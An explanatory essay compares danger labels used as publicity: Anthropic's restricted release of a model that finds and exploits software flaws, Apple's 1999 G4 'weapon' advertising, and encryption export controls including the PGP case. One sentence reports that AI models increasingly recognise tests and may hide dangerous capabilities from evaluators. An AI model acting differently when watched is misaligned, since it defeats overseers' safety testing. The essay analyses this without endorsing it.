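# When "Too Dangerous to Release" Becomes a Marketing Asset

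## What is a danger label, and how can it serve as publicity?

A danger label is a public statement or legal classification that marks a product as too dangerous for unrestricted sale, export or release. Governments apply such labels, and so do the companies that make the products. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, on television as "classified as a weapon by the US government", according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4*. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) announced a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, described how well it found and exploited software flaws, and said the company would not put it on general sale. The US government restricted sales of Apple's computer against the company's wishes, while Anthropic chose to restrict its own model.

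Both announcements implied that the product was powerful. Nobody restricts a slow computer or a clumsy hacking program, so a buyer who hears of the restriction may infer that the product works well. Steve Jobs, who ran Apple, made this inference explicit at the launch. Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* quotes him calling the G4 "so fast that it is classified as a supercomputer". Buyers discount a company's praise of its own machine, but this praise seemed to come from the Pentagon. A company that labels its own product dangerous lacks that outside authority, but it can present a boast as a confession, which journalists will report as news when they would have ignored a list of test scores. Anthropic's announcement also included test scores, crediting the withheld model with "the highest scores of any model yet developed" on a range of coding tasks. None of this proves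 that a label raises sales, since the same restriction turns customers away.

### The basic terms

An *official label* is a danger label that a government applies. AI models received one in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that two of Anthropic's models stayed suspended while its executives spent hours on calls with US officials, including the Commerce Secretary. A *self-declared label* is one that the product's maker applies, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

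Official labels on computers and software usually take the form of an *export control*, a rule that requires notifying a government, or getting its permission, before providing a product or technology to certain countries or foreign nationals. Under a US law of 1998, for example, a firm had to notify the Commerce Department and wait ten days for objections before selling a fast computer to a civilian buyer in any of 50 countries of concern. A government auditor explained the procedure at an October 1999 hearing, printed as the House Armed Services Committee's *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports* (2000). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls, and its definition of "export" in *§ 734.13 Export* includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, so an engineer can export a design by showing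 it to a foreign colleague in the same office.

*Staged release* means publishing a model in steps, from smaller to larger versions or from few users to many, while watching for misuse. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a program that writes text, releasing four sizes over nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). OpenAI argued in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the delay leaves time to analyse risks and that findings from a small model can guide the decision about a larger one.

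*Restricted access* means giving a model only to selected organisations or verified users. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven named partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Restricted access can last as long as the developer likes, whereas a staged release normally ends with everyone having the product. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises earlier work on "structured access", where the developer keeps the model behind an interface and can therefore monitor users and cut them off. By contrast, the developer cannot recall a downloaded model.

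A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, for instance how many steps of a simulated cyberattack it completes. An *independent evaluation* is one run by a body that neither built the model nor profits from its sale. Such tests can also make a model look safer than it is, which people who suspect exaggeration tend to forget. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

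A high score does not show how much danger a product adds, because some or all of that danger may already exist. *Marginal risk* is the danger a product adds to what people can already do with existing tools. A program that recites lock-picking instructions, for example, adds almost none if the same instructions fill the first page of a web search. Researchers can measure marginal risk with what Bengio and colleagues call an uplift study, which compares people doing a task with the model against people who have, say, only the internet. Suppose 40 of 100 novices complete a dangerous procedure with the model's help, and 35 of another 100 complete it without. The company could truthfully announce that 40 novices succeeded with its model, although only five more succeeded with it than without it.

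A model may or may not add much risk beyond that of tools already available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) describes the marginal risk of freely downloadable models as low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake intimate images of real people. Its assessment of software flaws applies to the models of early 2024, and both the models and the tools they are compared with have changed a good deal since. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available, so a danger label may well rest on a capability score alone.

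### True, believed, good for sales

In public arguments about danger labels, people tend to conflate whether the warning is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether it helps sell the product.

Halden, an invented firm, makes a program that opens electronic door locks. It announces that the program is too dangerous for general sale and that only vetted locksmiths may buy it. Any of the following very different reasons could explain the announcement.

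| True? | Believed? | Sells? | What happened at Halden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The program opens most hotel doors. The engineers discovered this on a business trip and took fright. Locksmiths queue for a licence. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The program opens most hotel doors and the engineers took fright. Locksmiths want nothing to do with it, and Halden loses a year's income. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The sales manager made up the danger as a slogan and tested nothing. The program happens to open most hotel doors. Orders triple. |
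| Yes | No | No | A lawyer pasted in a stock warning that nobody at Halden took seriously. The program does open the doors, but few people read the announcement and fewer buy. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The engineers tried the program on one old lock and drew the wrong conclusion. Newer locks defeat it, but the newspapers have made it famous. |
| No | Yes | No | The engineers made the same honest mistake, and the vetting scares off the few customers Halden had. |
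| No | No | Yes | Halden knows that the program does nothing a cheap gadget cannot do. The waiting list fills in a day. |
| No | No | No | The program is not finished. "Too dangerous" is an excuse for a missed deadline, and the customers cancel. |

All eight Haldens issue the same press release. A critic who concludes that the warning is false because it is good for business will be wrong about the Halden whose engineers are frightened and whose door has locksmiths queueing at it. A supporter who concludes that hotel doors are at risk because the engineers are sincere will be wrong about the Halden that tested one old lock. Even a burglar using the program would not show whether the sales manager wrote the warning.

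A profit motive can make a warning weaker evidence of danger. Suppose one in five programs like Halden's is dangerous, and Halden raises the alarm over 90 per cent of its dangerous products and 10 per cent of its harmless ones. Hearing the alarm should then raise a listener's confidence that the danger is real from 20 per cent to about 69 per cent. If alarms are so good for business that Halden raises them over 60 per cent of its harmless products, the same alarm should raise that confidence only to about 27 per cent. The listener then needs other evidence about the locks, such as a test of the program on a few doors.

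A company may not have a single belief about its own warning, because it is made up of many people. The journalist Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said employees at both firms doubted that anyone could safely release the newest internal models. Some of the staff who knew about those models feared that executives would put profit first. If that is right, laboratory staff and executives may differ on whether they believe the warning.

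Whether a danger label is accurate and whether it works as publicity are separate questions. Simon Willison, a software developer outside Anthropic, wrote of Mythos Preview that the security risks "really are credible here" and that he could accept the restriction. Someone could agree with him and still think the announcement was excellent marketing.

### What to ask of each case

The first of four questions to ask about any danger label is who applied it. A government can back its label with penalties, and the maker cannot remove it, whereas a maker can lift a self-declared label whenever it likes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes all the staged and restricted release arrangements it reviews as "decisions a developer makes about its own interface". Sometimes the two kinds of label mix, as when Apple chose to broadcast the government's classification in its advertisement.

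A danger label may also rest on a poor measure of danger. The American computer export rule of the 1990s rated machines in millions of theoretical operations per second. Stephen Bryen, a former head of the Pentagon's technology security office, told the House Armed Services Committee that the government had invented this unit. He did not think it measured what mattered for designing weapons, and would have looked instead at the number of processors and how tightly they were coupled to memory. He saw no point in controlling desktop computers. Dan Hoydysh, who spoke for the computer exporters, said of the unit, "6,000 is sure a lot of them, so it scares people". Hoydysh had machines to sell, but the criticism is harder to dismiss because Bryen, who wanted strict controls on true supercomputers, also objected to the unit. A score on a simulated cyberattack invites the same scrutiny, because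 it counts the steps completed in a test and gives little indication of how many real attackers couldn't already complete them.

A danger label often stops less than its wording suggests. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* states that an item can fall under the American export rules without needing a licence. The auditor at the 1999 hearing had counted 938 proposed sales of fast computers to civilian buyers in countries of concern over about thirteen months. Officials let 828 go ahead without a licence. They required licence applications for 101, of which they approved 16, refused six and returned 79 without action, which in practice blocked the sale. So the control stopped about 9 per cent of the proposed sales. That figure leaves out any sale that a firm never tried to make because of the rule, and it doesn't measure how much harm the blocked machines would have done.

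Self-declared labels also have gaps. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the model itself, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* records that the model leaked twelve days later. Even without a leak, withholding a model only keeps outsiders from using it. Its maker can still run it, and mistakes inside the company can cause harm outside. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, who attributed some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models.

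The maker may not be the only one to gain from a danger label. The organisations with access to Mythos Preview could look for flaws in their own software with a tool that their competitors might not have. A government that restricts a product gains a say over who gets it. At the 1999 hearing, witnesses disagreed about whether exporters had gained or lost. Gary Milhollin, who directed a research project on nuclear arms control, argued that the export rule had helped them. It had blocked a $250,000 sale by Digital Equipment to an Indian operator of plutonium-producing reactors. Compaq, which had since bought Digital, took in $31 billion a year, and Milhollin thought it should be glad to have escaped the embarrassment. Hoydysh told the committee that his members had lost sales, and that some had removed capability from their computers to get them under the limit.

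## How did Apple come to advertise a desktop computer as a weapon?

Apple based its advertisement on a real export rule. In the autumn of 1999, the Power Mac G4 exceeded one speed limit in the American export regulations, so a firm had to notify the government before shipping one to a bank in China. But nobody in the government had called the machine a weapon. Two months before the launch, the White House had announced that it would raise the limit because it thought computers this fast were impossible to control.

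### The limit of 2,000

The unit that Bryen and Hoydysh disliked was millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated a computer's rating from its hardware with a formula, rather than timing it on a real job. The formula counted extra processors at a little less than their full speed. In *Statement of Dan Hoydysh*, Hoydysh (2000) told the Senate that business machines using one model of Intel's Pentium III chip rated about 1,300 MTOPS with one processor, 2,400 with two and 9,000 with eight. Eight separate single-processor machines would total about 10,400.

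US export rules set different limits on computer speed for different countries. In January 1996 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, the forerunner of BIS, sorted countries into four "computer tiers". Tier 1 held close allies, and Tier 2 held countries of minimal concern. Tier 3 held the 50 countries of concern in the auditor's count, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Tier 4 held seven states under a near-total embargo, including Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

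At first a firm needed a licence to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military customer in Tier 3, or one above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian customer there. Between those two figures, the exporter had to work out for itself whether the customer was military or civilian. In 1997 several American firms shipped fast computers without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to military users in China, as the auditor, Harold Johnson, told the House Armed Services Committee. Congress responded with the ten-day notice rule, which became law in November 1997 and took effect the following February. The rule covered every sale above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 buyer, and any one government department could force a licence application by objecting in writing.

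Congress also made the figure of 2,000 slow to change, because the president could raise it only by sending Congress a report and then waiting 180 days. Officials had meant the 1996 limits to be short-lived. The Bureau of Export Administration (1996) described them as a way to free computers that were already widely available or would be within two years. According to the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (2000), the processor in a standard PC became eight times as fast in the roughly four years after Clinton's 1995 revision took effect.

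### The White House gives up on small computers

On 1 July 1999 Clinton announced new limits on computer exports. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) justified them by saying that widespread commercial availability made computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less "uncontrollable". At a briefing that day, transcribed in the White House's *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley* (1999), Podesta said that by the autumn anyone would be able to order a laptop above 2,000 MTOPS by post. Daley showed reporters a PlayStation games console and said that the old limits would have caught it, though he gave no rating. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said that trying to control a machine once it became a commodity was not "a realistic national security exercise".

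Some of the new limits applied from 3 August. The higher limits for advance notice and for military buyers in Tier 3 did not take effect until the 180-day wait ended on 23 January 2000. Podesta said he hoped Congress would shorten the wait so the change could take effect in the autumn, when the faster products reached the shops. The wait stayed at 180 days, and Apple released the G4 during it.

### The launch and the advertisement

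Apple unveiled the computer on 31 August 1999 at a publishing industry conference in San Francisco. Apple (1999) promised "supercomputer-level performance" of more than a billion floating-point operations (calculations on numbers with decimal points) per second. The press release, aimed at publishers and designers, did not mention export rules. *Apple battles Intel with new high-speed PC* (McIntosh, 1999), published in the *Independent*, put the British price of the cheapest model at £1,099.

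Jobs brought up the export rules himself on stage. He said the government considered the G4 a supercomputer and, according to Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”*, that Apple was "prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations worldwide". The television advertisement showed the computer surrounded by tanks. According to Tom's Hardware, it used the theme from the war film *The Great Escape*, and the narrator said the Pentagon wanted to make sure the G4 did "not fall into the wrong hands". The narrator ended by calling PCs with Intel's Pentium chips harmless.

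The day after the launch, *Apple's new computers threat to national security?* (1999), a post on the technology blog Techdirt, jokingly asked how much Apple had paid the government for the embargo and called it "brilliant PR".

### What the rule did to a G4

TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* puts the 450 MHz model at 2,775 MTOPS, close to the figure of about 2,700 that Hoydysh gave the House committee. The table compares 2,775 MTOPS with the limits in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), which applied from 3 August.

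| Who is buying the G4? | 3 August 1999 to 22 January 2000 | From 23 January 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| A design studio in London (Tier 1) | No licence, no notice | No change |
| A newspaper in Seoul (Tier 2) | No licence, no notice, since the licence limit was 20,000 MTOPS | No change |
| A bank in Mumbai (Tier 3, civilian) | Ten days' notice, since 2,775 is above 2,000; a licence only if a department objected | No licence, no notice |
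| An army office in Delhi (Tier 3, military) | Licence, since 2,775 is above 2,000 | No licence, no notice, since 2,775 is below 6,500 |
| A missile laboratory in Tier 3 | Licence | Licence |
| Anyone in Iran or Cuba (Tier 4) | Near-total embargo | No change |

The other two models fall into the same categories. If the rating is proportional to clock speed, the 400 MHz machine would be rated at about 2,470 MTOPS and the 500 MHz machine at about 3,080.

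Jobs's "over 50 nations" fits the 50 countries of Tier 3 plus the seven of Tier 4, but sales were "prohibited" only to the seven. An Indian or Chinese civilian could legally buy a G4 if the seller filed a form and no department objected within ten days, and a military buyer could apply for a licence.

Calling the G4 a weapon was further from the truth. The Commerce Department's rules cover dual-use goods, meaning civilian products that also have military uses. As TechJunkie argues, the G4 was one of those. Real weapons, such as artillery, warships and the tanks in Apple's advertisement, are on a separate Munitions List. Hoydysh complained to the Senate that Congress gave itself only 30 days to review removing an item from that list, but 180 days to review raising the computer limit.

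Later retellings misstate the export limits. TechJunkie says that Clinton's July 1999 decision raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS, but that decision raised it to 6,500. The 28,000 figure comes from a rule published more than a year later in the Federal Register (2000). Freethink says that the law drew its line at one gigaflop, a billion floating-point operations per second. The regulations set the limit at 2,000 MTOPS, a different unit, and the billion was Apple's own figure for the speed of its computer. Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* had made the same mistake in October 1999, saying that a billion calculations per second made the G4 a supercomputer under the export rules. Apple's narrator had mentioned the billion and the Pentagon in the same sentence, which probably contributed to the confusion.

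### Could Apple sell it or not?

Many reports say Apple could not sell the G4 in Tier 3 countries, which is odd if civilians there could legally buy one. Hoydysh told the Senate in May 2000 that Apple had been unable to sell the G4 in more than 50 countries until that January. The Associated Press article quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* makes the same claim in nearly the same words, so it probably repeats Hoydysh rather than independently confirming what he said. He was speaking for the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, which included Apple.

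The explanation comes from a House hearing in October 1999. Exporters had to name the final user of a machine when they gave notice. A firm selling a large computer to a research institute knew who that was, but Apple sold through distributors, who often sold to other distributors, so nobody knew the final users when a shipment left the United States. Apple could not fill in the form, so it gave up its Tier 3 sales until the limit rose. Hoydysh, a lobbyist, estimated the loss at tens of thousands of machines in the last quarter of 1999.

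William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, gave the committee a similar account. He said that at least one American company, which he did not name, had decided not to market PCs above 2,000 MTOPS in Tier 3 because of the notice rule, a decision he called voluntary. He did not think a ten-day official review of each computer was workable for machines that shops sold by the thousand.

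Both accounts can therefore be true. The government did not forbid the sales, but Apple's usual way of selling could not meet the government's conditions. Apple could presumably have sold G4s directly to named customers in Beijing or Mumbai, as makers of bigger machines did, but that would have meant building a different sales operation for a limit that had less than five months left. Milhollin, the arms control campaigner, thought the burden on industry insignificant, since the government required only a form and a ten-day wait. That was fair for the firms that were then sending in three or four notices a day between them, but much less fair for a company that wanted to ship desktop computers in bulk.

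Asiaweek reported that no G4s appeared at Apple's product launch in Hong Kong in October and blamed the US government. But the August rule lists Hong Kong in Tier 2, where a G4 needed neither notice nor licence, so the rule alone doesn't explain their absence. Apple may have worried that machines sold there would cross into mainland China, though Asiaweek didn't report this.

Apple was working against the restriction while advertising it. David Moody, a marketing director at Apple, told Asiaweek, "Boy, have we had fun with it", and said he expected no clearance before late January. On 28 October the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports asked Congress to bring in the higher limit at once (*CCRE Calls on House Armed Services Committee*, 1999). At the hearing that day, Hoydysh showed the committee some circuit boards and a G4 chip and said, "This is not a supercomputer," while Apple was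 telling its customers on television that it was.

Apple could not recover its lost Tier 3 sales by keeping quiet about why it had lost them. The reason made good publicity in the countries where it could sell the G4, so I see no need to call the advertising hypocritical.

### How dangerous was a G4?

A G4 could have helped someone design a weapon, but so could much slower machines. Reinsch told the House committee that American engineers had built the weapons in the US arsenal with computers rated below 1,000 MTOPS, and in many cases below 500. Hamre said at the July briefing that the Stealth fighter's designers had used the equivalent of a 100 MTOPS machine. By that standard, the Pentium PCs in Apple's joke were dangerous too. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers* puts a desktop computer with one Pentium III at about 1,300 MTOPS, below the limit. A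 computer with two of the Pentium III chips in Hoydysh's figures was rated at 2,400 and was subject to the same notice rule as the G4.

Milhollin gave the House committee the best argument for a limit near this level. He cited an Energy Department report that computers of about 4,000 MTOPS would directly help nuclear weapon designers in India, Pakistan and China. A single G4 fell short of that. A buyer could have linked several G4s, but could also have linked slower PCs, which were not restricted. Hoydysh quoted a congressional committee's finding that, up to about 50,000 MTOPS, a country's computing power depended only on how much it spent on linking ordinary machines. A G4 therefore probably added little risk.

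Calling a computer "uncontrollable" meant that officials could not stop its sale, not that it was harmless, and even that judgement was shaky. Johnson, the auditor, returned to Congress in May 2000 for the hearing printed as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000). He testified that the administration had raised the limits without defining "uncontrollable" or "widely available", had relied on manufacturers' forecasts instead of actual sales, and had not fully assessed the risk to national security. He thought a proper study might support quite different limits, perhaps at much higher speeds. Neither the official label nor the decision to remove it was based on a measurement of danger.

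### Old limits and new computers

In 1993 the Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 2,000, far above what ordinary desktop computers could then reach. By 1999 Apple had a desktop computer, used for work such as laying out magazines, that exceeded the limit. The computer was fast, but it counted as a supercomputer as much because the limit was six years old as because of the chip's speed. IBM announced a home PC above 2,000 MTOPS that October and, according to Hoydysh, ran into the same trouble.

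Outdated limits also waste enforcement officials' time. The 1997 law required Commerce officials to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it reached a Tier 3 country, including PCs and laptops. Reinsch complained that officials had to return whenever a bank or telephone company they had already checked bought another computer. The rules also became inconsistent. On 26 November 1999 the government raised its separate limit for general-purpose chips from 1,900 to 3,500 MTOPS. For the next eight weeks, a firm could apparently send a civilian in China a processor as fast as the G4's on its own without a licence, while a complete G4 still required notice.

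At the July briefing a reporter asked what the limits meant if a level that was "too dangerous" six months or a year earlier could suddenly be superseded. Reinsch replied that the United States consulted its allies regularly and that some of them wanted higher limits too. The question was a good one, and the limits kept rising over the next eighteen months. Until 22 January 2000 a military buyer in Tier 3 needed a licence for anything above 2,000 MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration raised the limit to 12,500 that August, and Bureau of Export Administration (2001) raised it to 85,000 the following January. Within a year, an army office that had needed a licence for a G4 could buy a computer thirty times as fast without one.

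A fixed speed limit eventually catches ordinary computers. Officials could have tied the limit to the speed of computers on general sale, so that it rose automatically. A reporter suggested something like this in July, and Hamre said the Pentagon had opposed it because people needed to judge each increase. Bryen proposed exempting every computer with fewer than eight processors. Reinsch answered that the administration had used the same idea to set its new civilian licence limit of 12,300 MTOPS, roughly the speed of eight Pentium IIIs. Eight of Intel's next chips would exceed 40,000 MTOPS, so a rule that counted processors would exempt much faster machines every time Intel improved its chips.

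The Congressional Research Service (2003) found that critics still considered MTOPS outdated, but there was no consensus on a replacement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* eventually replaced the unit with a formula measured in trillions of operations per second.

The restriction on the G4 ended less than five months after the launch, but Apple's version of events lasted much longer. In January 2014, TechJunkie found that Apple's tribute to thirty years of the Macintosh still described the G4 as "so powerful it was even classified as a weapon by the U.S. government".

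## What did classing encryption as a munition do for its makers?

Apple's desktop computer was never on the US Munitions List, but most encryption software was until the end of 1996, alongside warships and artillery. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Anyone who sent such software abroad without a licence risked prison. The classification brought one free program a great deal of press coverage, which may have helped it spread, but it also put the program's author under criminal investigation for three years. Software companies lobbied against the rules, which their foreign competitors quoted in advertisements.

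### Why the law treated software as arms

In the years after the Second World War, almost everyone who bought encryption equipment was a government or an army. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that officials therefore classed all of it as munitions, whatever its purpose. The State Department decided what went on the munitions list, but for cryptography it relied on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and wanted to go on reading them. Encryption was dangerous only indirectly, because it could stop an eavesdropper from learning about someone who planned to injure people.

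The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) controlled the export of encryption. *Cryptic Controversy* (Stay, 1997) quotes the entry, which covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", with exceptions for banking machines and some low-grade products. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which judged each application separately. Here too, "export" included showing technical data to a foreigner inside the United States. The maximum penalty was ten years in prison or a fine of a million dollars.

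A licence named the product and the actual customer, and it took weeks or months to get. Software makers often sold through resellers and did not know who the customer was. The same problem kept Apple's G4 out of 50 countries. For dual-use goods such as the G4, the Commerce Department considered whether a foreign supplier would make the sale instead. The munitions law had no such provision, so officials could refuse a sale even if the buyer could get an equivalent product elsewhere.

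In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, agreed on quicker export approval for products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. These products became known as "export-grade". Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could crack a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a month. In a well-designed cipher each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key, so a 128-bit key, which customers in the United States could buy, takes 2<sup>88</sup> (roughly 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>) times as much work.

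### The investigation of PGP

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner in Boulder, Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email. It used public-key cryptography, in which the recipient publishes one key for locking messages and keeps a second, secret key for unlocking them, so strangers can write to each other privately without first meeting to exchange a key. A 1991 Senate bill included a non-binding resolution that communications companies should make sure the government could read messages, so Zimmermann hurried to finish PGP and get strong encryption to the public before anyone could outlaw it.

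Zimmermann released PGP free of charge in June 1991. He recalled in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001) that he gave it to two friends. One put it on a network for political activists, and the other posted it to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, with the tag "US only". The tag was only advisory, though Zimmermann believed it controlled where the posting went.

The first version of PGP was weaker than its reputation. It used Bass-O-Matic, a cipher Zimmermann had invented himself, which was not secure, according to the journalist Garfinkel in *My Secret Life with Phil Zimmermann*. Volunteers from several countries helped him replace it, and version 2.0 came out in September 1992. The US Customs Service became interested soon after.

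Customs agents questioned Zimmermann in February 1993. Reason's *Code Blues* reports that an encryption company received a subpoena that September for documents about him, PGP and ViaCrypt, the commercial version. The same month, prosecutors in San Jose told him that he was a target of their investigation, according to *Cipher Probe* (Bulkeley, 1994), a *Wall Street Journal* article. His lawyer said he could face 51 months in prison. In November 1994 Customs officers stopped him at Dulles airport on his way home from a speaking tour. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for another programmer's lawsuit against the export rules, Zimmermann said that they interrogated him and refused his requests for a lawyer.

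MIT Press then tested the rules with a book. In January 1995 it asked the State Department to confirm that a printed copy of PGP's source code, the instructions a programmer writes, was not subject to export control. It received no answer and published the book that March for $55. The book used a typeface that scanners could read, so a buyer abroad could turn the pages back into a working program. Zimmermann heard informally that the State Department, the NSA and the Commerce Department could not agree on a reply. The government had already allowed the export of a different book of encryption code but refused a licence for a floppy disk containing the same code.

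On 11 January 1996 the government dropped the case. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* reports that the US attorney gave no reason. Diffie and Landau suspect the reason was the MIT book, because prosecutors would have had to explain why a disk was a weapon and a book was not. Another possible reason is that Zimmermann said he had neither posted PGP on the Internet nor sent it overseas, which would have made a conviction difficult. No court ever decided whether putting a program on the Internet counted as exporting it.

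### The T-shirt and the defence fund

In 1995 Adam Back, a British programmer, implemented the RSA algorithm, the public-key method that PGP used, in a few lines of Perl code. According to *RSA munitions T-shirt*, he put them at the foot of his emails in protest. A shop in El Paso, Texas, printed the code on a T-shirt, along with a machine-readable bar code.

The shop's managing director, Don Henson, wrote in *Over 500 'Munitions T-shirts' Shipped!* (1995) that customers could "become an international arms dealer for the price of a tshirt". The shirts cost $15.95 to $29.95, depending on size. Henson explained that a wearer exported cryptographic material if a foreigner saw the shirt, and he said the shop would refund anyone the police arrested. One customer planned to wear his near international arrivals at Boston's airport, and another had already worn his to visit a Russian researcher.

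Henson wrote that the government had classified the shirt as a munition, but he cited no ruling and had worked this out from the regulations. His reading was not far-fetched, though. In July 1998, *RSA in perl illegal to export* (Back, 1998) discussed the same tiny program as an example in a lawsuit by Peter Junger, who argued that the rules stopped him from teaching cryptography to a class that included foreign students.

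A quarter of the profits from North American sales went to Zimmermann's legal defence fund. Even if the shirts had cost nothing to make, the first 500 would have raised less than $4,000, so the shirt was more valuable as a joke than as a fundraiser. The joke worked in Washington. In Route Fifty's *The latest weapon in encryption war*, Robert Gellman, a former chief counsel to a House subcommittee, called the shirt "a weapon in the policy battle over encryption" and a sign that government policy was bankrupt, and told readers where to buy it.

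The Zimmermann Legal Defense Fund collected money from around the world to pay a team of lawyers in several American cities, some of whom also worked without pay. *Welcome to the ZLDF!*, the fund's preserved website, ridiculed the idea that private conversation had replaced communism as the threat. It also made a serious argument about marginal risk, pointing out that *Scientific American* had described the algorithm to readers worldwide years earlier.

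The investigation, however, kept Zimmermann from using his best argument. He had wanted PGP to reach people abroad who needed protection from their own governments. Zimmermann (2021) wrote in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* that he could not say so at the time because it would have helped the prosecutor prove intent. Apple's marketing staff did not have this worry when they told television viewers that the Pentagon feared their computer.

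### Did the investigation spread PGP?

Zimmermann wrote in 2001 that the Customs officials investigating PGP had not realised they "would help propel PGP's popularity", and he repeated the claim in 2021. His online biography, *Philip Zimmermann*, instead says that PGP became the most widely used email encryption program "despite government persecution". Both could be true, since an investigation can frighten off some users and attract others. But all three statements come from Zimmermann, looking back on a fight he won, and none includes a count of users.

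PGP was popular before the authorities took an interest. Zimmermann describes "pent-up demand" after the 1991 release, and version 2.0 appeared in about ten languages. The subheading of Bulkeley's article, "Popularity Overseas Of Encryption Code Has the U.S. Worried", suggests that this popularity may even have caused the investigation.

A correspondent in Latvia emailed Zimmermann that PGP was "widespread from Baltic to Far East now", and the email is one of the few pieces of evidence from the time. Johnson, in *The Crypto Wars*, dates it to late 1991, which would make it evidence of rapid early growth. Zimmermann's court declaration dates it to the day in October 1993 when Boris Yeltsin shelled the Russian parliament, and Bulkeley's article also links it to that crisis. The later date is surely right. The investigation had been in the newspapers for only a few weeks by then, so the spread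 of PGP that the Latvian described probably owed little to the publicity. The Latvian may also have been exaggerating.

PGP's later growth is hard to attribute to the investigation because patent concerns about using it eased at about the same time. RSA Data Security held a licence to the patent on the RSA algorithm and accused Zimmermann of using it without permission. Its lawyers wrote to universities and online services demanding that they remove PGP. Bulkeley reported in April 1994 that few companies used PGP as a result. MIT then made PGP legitimate for non-commercial use by building it on code that RSA had released free. Some people who had avoided PGP for fear of a patent claim could now use it, whether or not they had heard of the grand jury.

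Bulkeley's article ran on the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* and described Zimmermann as fast becoming "a folk hero". A free program with no advertising budget could hardly have reached the paper's readers otherwise, and some of them probably installed it. Zimmermann's claim is plausible but unproven, because he gives no monthly download figures from before and after September 1993.

Zimmermann made no money from the free version of PGP. ViaCrypt sold a licensed version in the United States for $100, and by the time of his court declaration he was chairman of a new company, PGP Inc. The publicity may eventually have been worth something to him, but he could not have counted on that when the Customs agents called.

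### "Not for export" as a sales line

American software companies sold the same product in two encryption strengths. At first, Netscape offered the 128-bit version of Navigator, an early web browser, in the United States only through direct purchase. Tech Monitor reported that after months of negotiation the State Department let Netscape offer it to American residents online. Netscape pointed out that no other company's products had that approval. In *Netscape does the right thing*, Robichaux (1996), a mailing list reader, recommended a $49 manual because its disc included the 128-bit browser. The manual had a small yellow "NOT FOR EXPORT" tag on its back cover, where it was unlikely to attract customers.

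Microsoft (1996) announced a 128-bit version of Internet Explorer as "the state of the art in Internet security technology", free to users in the United States who completed an affidavit. Everyone else got a 40-bit version. The following year, in *Beef Up Your Security with Our 128-bit Version*, Microsoft promised customers in the United States and Canada "the toughest-to-crack code available in the industry today" and, on the same page, asked the government to ease export controls.

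Like Apple, Microsoft promoted a product while lobbying against the restriction on it. But Microsoft presented the restriction as an inconvenience and did not quote the government's fears as proof of quality. It had reason to be careful, because foreign readers learned from the same page that Microsoft was giving them a worse version. Apple did not have this problem, because it had no slower export version of the G4.

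Writers seem to have used "military-grade" more than sellers did. Reason put it in quotation marks when describing PGP, and Stay used it without them. Microsoft's pages gave the number of bits instead.

Foreign companies made the most use of the American export rules. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, collected examples from their websites. JCP, a British firm, called exported American tools "crippled". SSH, a Finnish one, listed freedom from American restrictions among six reasons to buy its software. Cybernetica, in Estonia, explained why it didn't care about export restrictions: "Because there are none." Even earlier, SecureScape Technologies, an Israeli start-up, had announced a product that gave foreign users of Netscape the same encryption strength as Americans. Its *Announcing Strong Encryption for International Versions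 of Netscape* (1996) argued that weak encryption could be worse than none because it made people feel safe.

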